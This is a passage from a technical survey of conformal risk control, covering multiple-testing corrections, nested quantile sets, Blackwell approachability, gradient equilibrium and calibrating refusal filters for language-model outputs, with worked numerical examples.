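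Further risks still increase the correction indirectly, because they often add parameters. With eight values for each of two parameters, there are 64 settings. If δ is 10%, the Bonferroni correction, which is the simplest, tests each setting at 10%/64, or about 0.16%. With 1,000 independent calibration points and losses between 0 and 1, the measured loss must then be at least 5.7 percentage points below the target to pass a test based on Hoeffding's inequality, compared with 3.4 points for a single setting. With four parameters and 4,096 settings, the margin is 7.3 points. The margin grows slowly, but if the target is 10%, a margin of 7.3 points requires a measured loss of 2.7% or less.

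Pareto testing, which Bracha Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues proposed in 2022, reduces this cost. It uses one part of the data to find the settings that no other setting beats on every objective, and puts the most promising first. It then tests them in that order on the rest of the data and stops at the first failure. To certify any unsafe setting, it must first certify the earliest unsafe one, which happens with probability at most δ, so each test can use the full 10%. In the example above, if half the data go into the search, the remaining 500 calibration points give a margin of 4.8 points, regardless of the number of settings.

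Unlike Rolling RC, these methods certify a fixed setting, and only for independent data from one distribution.

### Using up the risk budget

Conformal risk control needs no correction for several losses that share one parameter, because its guarantee applies to each expected loss separately. But it usually leaves part of the permitted risk unused, even for a single loss, because it assumes the largest possible loss on the new data point.

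Bai and Ramdas recover part of this unused budget. Suppose a particular new point is added to n calibration points. Each of the n + 1 points can be treated as the new one, with the others as calibration data. For exchangeable data and a method that ignores the order of the calibration points, the expected loss is within the target exactly when, for every possible sample, these n + 1 losses total at most (n + 1) times the target. The unused budget is the permitted total minus the actual total. Their method, recertification, divides it equally among the n + 1 points and picks the least conservative setting that stays within the enlarged budgets for every possible new point.

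They give a small example with two types of data point. A setting λ between 0 and 1 gives a loss of 1 − λ on type H and half that on type L. Both calibration points are of type L, and the target is 0.5. Ordinary conformal risk control gives λ = 0.5, and a version with a sharper bound on the new point's loss gives 0.25. If the new point is of type H, the three losses at λ = 0.25 are 0.75, 0.3 and 0.3, which total 1.35 out of a permitted 1.5. Each loss can therefore rise by 0.05, so λ can fall to 0.2. (A new point of type L would allow an even lower value.) Further rounds lower λ towards 0.125.

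With several risks, the method computes the unused budget for each one, and the new setting has to satisfy all of them. For convex losses and a continuous range of settings, Bai and Ramdas prove that each round multiplies the distance to the final setting by at most n/(n + 1), whatever the number of risks. With n = 50, at least 63% of the distance is gone after 50 rounds. The final setting can't be lowered for any calibration sample without raising it for another or breaking a guarantee. For nonconvex losses, such as the miss indicator, each round is still valid and never makes the setting more conservative.

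In an experiment with 50 calibration images from CIFAR-100, a collection of images in 100 classes, 500 rounds raised the average loss from 14.21% to 14.95%, against a target of 15%, and shrank the average prediction set from 10.77 to 8.92 labels. This experiment had only one loss. How much the sets shrink also depends on how much of the allowed loss is unused. A different family of settings left little unused, and the sets hardly changed.

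The argument relies on exchangeability, so it doesn't hold for arbitrary sequences. Rolling RC instead uses feedback to bring the binding risk to its allowed level.

### Several coverage levels at once

Some users need several sets for the same prediction. A hospital planning for an epidemic might want a 50% interval for routine staffing and a 95% interval for emergency supplies. Because each level has its own set, both levels can be exactly on target, unlike two miscoverage targets on one set. The sets must also be nested, so that a higher level never has the smaller set.

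Separate feedback rules don't guarantee that a 90% interval stays at least as wide as an 80% interval. Suppose γ is 0.5, the 90% interval has a half-width of 2.02 and the 80% interval has a half-width of 2.00. If the forecast is off by 2.01, the 90% interval contains the true value and its half-width shrinks to 1.97, while the 80% interval misses and its half-width grows to 2.40. In *Calibrated Multi-Level Quantile Forecasting*, Ding, Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025) ran separate rules on forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in the United States and found thresholds in the wrong order in 87% of rounds on average.

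Sorting the thresholds before showing them to the user restores their order but can move coverage away from its target. Suppose that in 3% of rounds the thresholds cross and the outcome lies between them. Before sorting, the nominal 80% set contains the outcome in these rounds and the nominal 90% set misses it. Sorting swaps these results, so long-run coverage falls from 80% to 77% for the first set and rises from 90% to 93% for the second. Ding and colleagues prove that such failures can persist for any step size.

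Their method, MultiQT, keeps two versions of the thresholds. The hidden version may be out of order. The displayed version is the closest ordered one, found by replacing neighbouring thresholds that are out of order with their average. In the example, both half-widths become 2.185. MultiQT then updates the hidden thresholds according to whether the *displayed* sets missed, so the telescoping equation holds for the sets the user sees. It remains to show that the hidden thresholds stay bounded.

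The example suggests why they do. While the displayed half-widths are equal, the two sets hit or miss together, so the hidden 90% half-width gains 0.1γ, or 0.05, on the 80% one in every round, whatever the outcome. It is 0.43 behind, so the two are back in order after nine rounds. The same drift that made it impossible to meet two targets exactly with one set here separates the two levels until each has the size it needs. The formal proof covers adversarial sequences and uses a general condition that Ding and colleagues call inward flow.

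MultiQT works with quantile forecasts. A pair of these, such as the 5% and 95% forecasts, gives a 90% interval. In tests on epidemic and energy forecasts, MultiQT improved calibration considerably, while the average quantile loss (the pinball loss) stayed about the same or improved slightly, so the additional levels reduced accuracy little, if at all.

Ochoa Rivera and Tewari (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction*, propose two other methods for nested sets. The projected-gradient method also puts the thresholds in order, but it starts the next update from the ordered version, so the plain telescoping argument no longer applies. The exponentiated-gradient method updates the gaps between neighbouring thresholds. Since the gaps always stay positive, the thresholds can't cross. (The paper describes earlier online methods as limited to one level, which overlooks MultiQT.)

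Their theorems bound the average squared distance between the thresholds and the true quantiles. This is more informative than long-run coverage because errors in opposite directions can't cancel. However, the theorems assume that every score between 0 and the maximum has some minimum probability density, so they don't cover arbitrary sequences. For a given step size, one term in each bound also grows with the number of levels K, like K for the projected method and like K² for the other. Part of this growth occurs because the bounds add up the errors of all levels.

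In a simulation with nine levels and 50,000 rounds, the exponentiated method followed the true quantiles more closely than separate rules did, while the projected method did about as well as separate rules. The set-up suits the exponentiated method because all the true quantiles moved up and down together, so only the gaps at the two ends changed. The simulated scores also fell within a narrow moving band and had zero density elsewhere, so the theorems don't apply to this test.

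The second test used monthly US inflation since 1950 and 99 coverage levels. All the methods ended up with small coverage errors, but those that kept the sets nested converged to their coverage targets more slowly than separate rules did. The nested methods also gave smoother intervals.

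## What if the risks pull in opposite directions?

Theorem 2 can cap every risk because one output, the full set, is safe for all of them. Some pairs of risks have no such output. Suppose a camera inspects parts on a production line, and the method either flags a part as faulty or clears it. Clearing a faulty part is a false negative, and flagging a sound part is a false positive. Flagging every part prevents all false negatives but makes every sound part a false positive, and clearing every part does the reverse.

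Suppose the user wants false negatives in at most 10% of rounds and false positives in at most 20%. An opponent who decides the truth after seeing the method's decision can make every flagged part sound and every cleared part faulty. Every round then has exactly one error, so the two error rates sum to 100%. No method can meet both targets, because they sum to only 30%.

This opponent is extreme, because a real part is faulty or sound before the camera sees it. Suppose instead that a fair coin decides whether each part is faulty, and the image contains no information about the result. If the method flags a part with probability p, the chance of a false positive is p/2 and the chance of a false negative is (1 − p)/2. These add up to 1/2 for every p, which is still above 0.3.

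Feedback can't remove this conflict. Suppose we give each risk its own entry, as in Rolling RC, and flag a part whenever the entry for false negatives is larger. Against the opponent who decides last, false negatives would settle at 45% and false positives at 55%, each 35 percentage points above its target, and both entries would grow without limit. If both entries keep rising together on a real stream, the targets may therefore be out of reach.

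An accurate base learner could make both errors rare on real images. When coverage was the only risk, the base learner's quality affected the size of the sets but not the guarantee. When risks conflict, its quality can determine whether the targets are achievable.

### Blackwell's condition

In 1956, David Blackwell studied repeated games in which every round produces a vector of payoffs instead of a single number. In risk control, the vector contains a loss for each risk, and the learner wants the average vector to end up in the region where every risk is at or below its target. A region is approachable if some strategy brings the average arbitrarily close to it against any opponent.

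Blackwell found the exact condition for this when the payoffs are bounded and the region is closed and convex, as it is here. In terms of risks, the learner must have a suitable output for every choice of non-negative weights w₁, …, wₖ. Whatever the true answer is, that output has to satisfy

w₁l₁ + … + wₖlₖ ≤ w₁r₁ + … + wₖrₖ.

The weights determine how much each error counts. An output that is safe for every risk, as in Theorem 2, satisfies the inequality for every set of weights. Blackwell's condition is weaker, because the learner may use a different output for each set of weights.

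We can use the condition to find the feasible targets for the camera. This calculation is not in the papers cited here. Let w₁ and r₁ be the weight and target for false negatives, and w₂ and r₂ those for false positives. If the opponent decides last, flagging can lead to a weighted loss of w₂, and clearing can lead to a weighted loss of w₁. The smaller of these losses must be at most w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ for all weights, which is true exactly when r₁ + r₂ ≥ 1.

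The method can do better by randomising if the opponent has to decide whether the part is faulty before the random draw. Flagging with probability w₁/(w₁ + w₂) gives an expected cost of at most w₁w₂/(w₁ + w₂), whether the part is faulty or sound. Requiring this bound to be no more than w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ for all weights gives the condition √r₁ + √r₂ ≥ 1.

| Target for false negatives | Lowest feasible target for false positives if the truth is decided last | Lowest feasible target if the method randomises after the truth is fixed |
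|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75% | 25% |
| 10% | 90% | 46.8% |
| 1% | 99% | 81% |

In the last column's case, the sum reaches 1/2 only when the targets are equal. When they are unequal, the opponent can do more harm with a biased coin.

Blackwell also gave a strategy, which weights each loss by how far its average so far exceeds its target. Suppose both targets are 25%, and the averages so far are 30% for false negatives and 27% for false positives. The excesses are 5 and 2 points, so the method flags the next part with probability 5/7. The expected weighted loss is then 10/7, or about 1.43, for either kind of part, which is below the inequality's limit of 7 × 0.25 = 1.75. If both averages are within their targets, either decision is acceptable.

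*Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent* (Lee, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2026) restates the result that the distance to the region after T rounds is at most 2L/√T, where L is the length of the longest payoff vector. In the camera example L is 1, so the average expected losses are within 0.02 of the region after 10,000 rounds. The actual errors also vary by chance.

### Coverage against interval length

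Coverage and interval length conflict in a similar way. A method can avoid every miss by predicting the full interval, which is as long as possible, or reduce the length to zero by predicting the empty interval, which always misses. Principato and Stoltz (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability*, recast ACI's setting as a game with these two payoffs. They keep a fixed list of n calibration scores, so the method chooses from n + 2 intervals: one for each score, the empty interval, and a full interval based on a known upper limit on the error. The true outcome affects the game only through the shortest of these intervals that contains it.

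Their strategy, BO-ACI, forecasts the probabilities of these cases and outputs the shortest interval whose predicted chance of a miss is at most α. The forecaster has to be calibrated, meaning that in the rounds where it gives a particular forecast, the observed frequencies match that forecast in the long run. The long-run share of misses is then at most α on every sequence.

On exchangeable data, the average length also approaches that of split conformal prediction. If α is a multiple of 1/(n + 1), the limit may be the next longer interval. Principato and Stoltz know of no earlier method with both properties. They cite Zaffran and colleagues, who showed in 2022, under a simplifying assumption, that ACI's intervals are longer on average for exchangeable data, by an amount proportional to γ.

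Against an adversary, BO-ACI guarantees only that its intervals are no longer than the full interval, which is no restriction. Little more is possible, because if every outcome lies beyond the largest calibration score, only the full interval covers it, and a method that misses at most 10% of the time must output the full interval at least 90% of the time. A trivial scheme that outputs nine full sets for every empty one does this too. Unlike that scheme, BO-ACI produces shorter intervals when the data allow it, without advance knowledge of what kind of data to expect. However, the main theorem covers only the limit and does not bound how quickly the averages reach it.

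### Gradient equilibrium

ACI also belongs to a second general framework. *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* (Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani, 2025) defines gradient equilibrium to mean that the average of an online learner's gradients tends to zero over time. The gradient is the slope of the current round's loss at the current parameter, or a vector of slopes if there are several parameters. For squared error, gradient equilibrium means that the predictions are neither too high nor too low on average.

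For the pinball loss with a 90% target, the slope with respect to the half-width is +0.1 after a hit and −0.9 after a miss. The average slope is zero exactly when one round in ten is a miss. Gradient descent moves the half-width against the slope, which gives the feedback rule from the worked example. The theory also covers other losses, because r − lₜ can take the place of a true gradient.

Neither gradient equilibrium nor low regret implies the other, even when the loss is |θ| in every round. If θ approaches zero from above, the regret per round vanishes, but the slope is always 1. If θ alternates between 1 and −1, the slopes cancel, but the loss is 1 in every round, and so is the regret per round, because θ = 0 would have had no loss.

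Lee and colleagues prove that gradient equilibrium and approachability are equivalent, in the sense that an algorithm for either problem can solve the other with an error of the same order. To turn a gradient equilibrium problem into an approachability problem, they use the negative gradients as payoffs and zero as the target region. To solve an approachability problem with a gradient equilibrium algorithm, they use the algorithm to supply the weights, and the learner picks an output that satisfies Blackwell's inequality for those weights.

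Blackwell's condition is therefore necessary and sufficient for gradient equilibrium when the parameters are unrestricted. Earlier work had only a sufficient condition, restorativity, which requires that the gradient step never point further outward once θ is at least some distance h from the origin. Rolling RC's safeguard bounds have this effect for a single parameter, because the loss is below r when θ is above M and above r when θ is below m.

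The number of parameters explains the difference between the rates 1/T and 1/√T. A single restorative parameter stays within fixed limits, so the telescoping sum gives a gap of order 1/T. With several parameters, a step can go sideways, at right angles to the line from the origin. By Pythagoras's theorem, such a step adds up to (γL)² to the squared distance, where L now bounds the length of the gradient. After T rounds, θ can be about γL√T away from the origin, and dividing by γT leaves L/√T. For a start at the origin, the full bound is

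√(L²/T + 2Lh/(γT)).

With L = 1, h = 10, γ = 0.5 and 10,000 rounds, this is 0.064, compared with the 0.0021 that telescoping gives for a single parameter. In Theorem 2, the faster rate still holds for several risks because the full set lowers every entry separately, so none can drift upward through sideways steps.

### When the parameter has a limit

A user may refuse intervals above a certain width because they are useless for the decision at hand. The learner can then no longer output the full set, which was the safe choice for coverage. *Constrained Gradient Equilibrium* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies when the average gradient can still go to zero under such a limit.

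Earlier results for bounded parameters often proved something weaker, because they added a correction to the gradient whenever the parameter was at its limit. Suppose a forecaster may only give probabilities between 0 and 1/2, and the event happens every time. If the forecast is always 1/2, the gradient is 1/2 − 1 = −1/2, and a correction of +1/2 brings the total to zero. The corrected condition then holds, even though every forecast is too low by 1/2. Zhang and colleagues therefore require the average gradient to vanish without the correction.

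Without the limit, the forecaster can easily do this by repeating the last outcome, which makes the errors telescope. Zhang and colleagues prove that it can be impossible when forecasts are confined to the interval from 0 to 1/2. In their proof, the opponent tosses a coin once. If it lands heads, the event never happens. If it lands tails, the event never happens in the first half of the run and always happens in the second half.

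During the first half, the forecaster can't tell which sequence it is facing. To be unbiased on tails, it would have to forecast 1/2 in every round. But on heads, the first-half forecasts alone would make the average too high by 1/4. Lower forecasts in the first half reduce the error on heads and increase it on tails by the same amount, so the expected error is at least 1/8, however long the run is.

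In hindsight, a constant forecast would have worked in both cases: 0 on heads and 1/2 on tails. Some constant forecast would also have worked for each run ending before round T. The outcomes change at most once. So neither a feasible target over the whole run nor a nearly constant environment is enough. The difficulty arises within the second half on tails, where no permitted forecast is unbiased.

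Now suppose that in every window of H consecutive rounds, the event happens at most half the time. The forecaster can forecast 0 for the first H rounds and then always forecast the average of the last H outcomes, which never exceeds 1/2. Each outcome adds 1/H of its value to each of the next H forecasts, so its full value is eventually counted, except near the start and end of the run. The sum of the forecasts therefore falls short of the sum of the outcomes by at most H, and the average error over T rounds is at most H/T. For H = 10 and T = 1,000, this bound is one percentage point.

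### Several parameters under a shared limit

Feasibility in every window is always enough for a single parameter with convex losses, but it may not be with two parameters. In another example, the learner issues two non-negative forecasts whose squares may sum to at most 1, so raising one close to 1 forces the other close to 0. The opponent sees both forecasts, then picks the outcome and which forecast to score. Zhang and colleagues show that this opponent can keep the average error from approaching zero, even though some fixed pair of forecasts would have been exactly unbiased in every window.

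Zhang and colleagues' exact conditions extend Blackwell's inequality from single rounds to blocks of H rounds. The inward-flow condition that Ding and colleagues used for nested prediction sets is a special case. Because the exact conditions can be hard to check, Zhang and colleagues also give an algorithm for a simpler case, in which every window leaves some slack. This means that for every direction in which errors could accumulate, some fixed permitted action would have pushed the window's total the opposite way by a certain margin per round.

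The algorithm works in blocks of H rounds:

1. Add up all the gradients so far and find the direction of the sum.
2. Start a new low-regret learner, and let it minimise the part of the gradient that points in this direction.
3. At the end of the block, update the sum and start again.

If the margin is at least the learner's regret per round, the new gradients don't add to the existing error in its current direction. The average gradient is then at most L√(H/T) + LH/T, which is about 0.033 for L = 1, H = 10 and T = 10,000 rounds. Longer blocks make it easier for the learner to stay within the margin but slow down convergence. The user also has to know a suitable H, which requires an assumption about future data.

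In the experiments, the learner saw each constraint only after acting, so Zhang and colleagues allowed violations and measured how they accumulated. They compared a practical version of their method with ordinary gradient descent, the lazy gradient descent behind MultiQT, and a method designed for low regret under changing constraints.

One test used toxicity scores for language-model responses. For each prompt, the learner set a threshold and accepted any of 40 candidate responses with a machine score at or below it. The highest reference toxicity among the accepted responses had to average a target level. The threshold also had to stay no more than 10% below the largest one that would have met the target over the current window of ten prompts. The new method had the lowest final constraint violation and kept the toxicity error small, while all three alternatives built up much larger toxicity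 errors.

The results were less one-sided elsewhere. In a simulated forecasting task, lazy gradient descent also kept both quantities low. For volatility forecasts of Fannie Mae stock, with coverage targets of 90% and 70% and a penalty for excess width, the new method had the smallest final coverage error but exceeded the width limits by more than ordinary gradient descent did. The paper's plots of these comparisons suggest that the method can balance the two goals well, but a user still has to decide how much extra width a smaller coverage error is worth.

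### Loosening a target or referring the case

If the targets can't all be met, the simplest remedy is to loosen one. A factory with a firm limit on false negatives can control that risk alone and monitor false positives as a measure of quality. This works because flagging every part is then a safe output. Merging both errors into one number doesn't remove the conflict, as the F1 score of a label list shows.

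Another remedy is to add an output that avoids both errors, such as sending the part to a human inspector. The following rule is not in the cited papers, but it needs only the upper half of the Rolling RC proof. The base learner gives each part a fault score between 0 and 1. The method clears a part only if its score is below 1 − θ¹ and flags it only if its score is above θ². If neither condition holds, an inspector decides. If both hold, the method may clear or flag the part.

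A false negative raises θ¹, so the method clears fewer parts, and a false positive raises θ², so it flags fewer. Once θ¹ reaches 1, the method clears nothing, so false negatives stop and θ¹ falls. The same applies to θ² and false positives. Neither θ¹ nor θ² can exceed 1 + γ. With γ = 0.05 and both starting at 0.5, each error rate therefore exceeds its target by at most 11/T on every sequence.

Referring parts takes up the inspector's time. With targets of 10% and 20%, the opponent who decides last can force the method to refer at least 70% of parts, because every part the method decides itself produces an error. If a fair coin decides instead and the image is uninformative, half of the method's own decisions are wrong on average, so it has to refer at least 40%. Limiting referrals would add a third risk to control, and the conflict would return.

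### Setting thresholds in order on exchangeable data

For exchangeable data, *MultiRisk* includes the penalty for abstaining in its calibration. It was designed to filter the output of generative models. Several filters check each answer in a fixed order of priority, each with a score and a threshold. The first score above its threshold triggers a response, such as a refusal, that has a specified penalty. A filter's loss is this penalty if that filter stops the answer, and 0 otherwise.

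These losses respond to the thresholds in opposite ways. Raising the second threshold lowers the second loss because fewer answers fail that filter, but raising the first threshold can increase the second loss because more answers reach the second filter.

The method handles this by setting the thresholds one after another. Suppose there are 99 calibration prompts and two filters, every refusal counts as a loss of 1, and each filter has a budget of 0.10. The method sets the first threshold as low as it can while stopping at most nine answers. It then sets the second as low as it can while stopping at most nine of the remaining answers. As in conformal risk control, it reserves the tenth refusal in each budget for the new prompt.

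If costs vary, the method needs a further correction because it uses the same calibration data to set both thresholds. With costs between 0.5 and 1, it sets the second threshold as if the first budget were 0.005 smaller. This assumes a slightly higher first threshold than the one actually used, and so overestimates the number of answers at the second filter.

Each filter's expected cost is then within its budget if the data are exchangeable, the costs are bounded, and the highest thresholds meet every budget. Under further conditions, including continuous scores, little of the budget goes unused. For three filters, 500 calibration prompts and costs between 0.5 and 1, the unused parts are at most 0.003, 0.011 and 0.035. The bound is looser for later filters because the corrections accumulate.

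The condition on the highest thresholds is easy to meet because a filter that stops nothing incurs no loss, so MultiRisk has a setting that is safe for every budget. It avoids the conflict by trying to minimise the competing loss, which comes from the answers that get through, without guaranteeing any limit on it.

The researchers tested the method with three filters on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of questions for safety research. They used 500 prompts for calibration and 500 for testing, and averaged the results over 10 random splits. A language model with about seven billion parameters generated the answers. Two filters used harmfulness scores from Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, and one used perplexity, which is higher when the language model assigns lower probability to its own text. Failing any filter led to a refusal. A separate reward model scored how unhelpful each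 answer or refusal was.

The researchers varied one budget at a time from 10% to 50% of the largest observed cost, in 101 steps, and kept the other two at 10%. The measured costs stayed close to their budgets. Learn then Test with a Bonferroni correction left more of the budgets unused, and the answers it let through had a higher total cost. A simpler version of the researchers' method, without the finite-sample corrections, performed almost the same as the full one, so this experiment doesn't show how much the corrections help. The paper proves that the simpler version can exceed its budgets by any amount in unfavourable cases.

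The budgets in this experiment limited the loss from refusals, not the harm in the answers that reached the user. A larger budget lets the method refuse more often, which should remove more harmful answers if the scores are accurate. But anyone who needs a guaranteed limit on harmful answers would have to add that limit as a second constraint, then check whether any setting can satisfy both.
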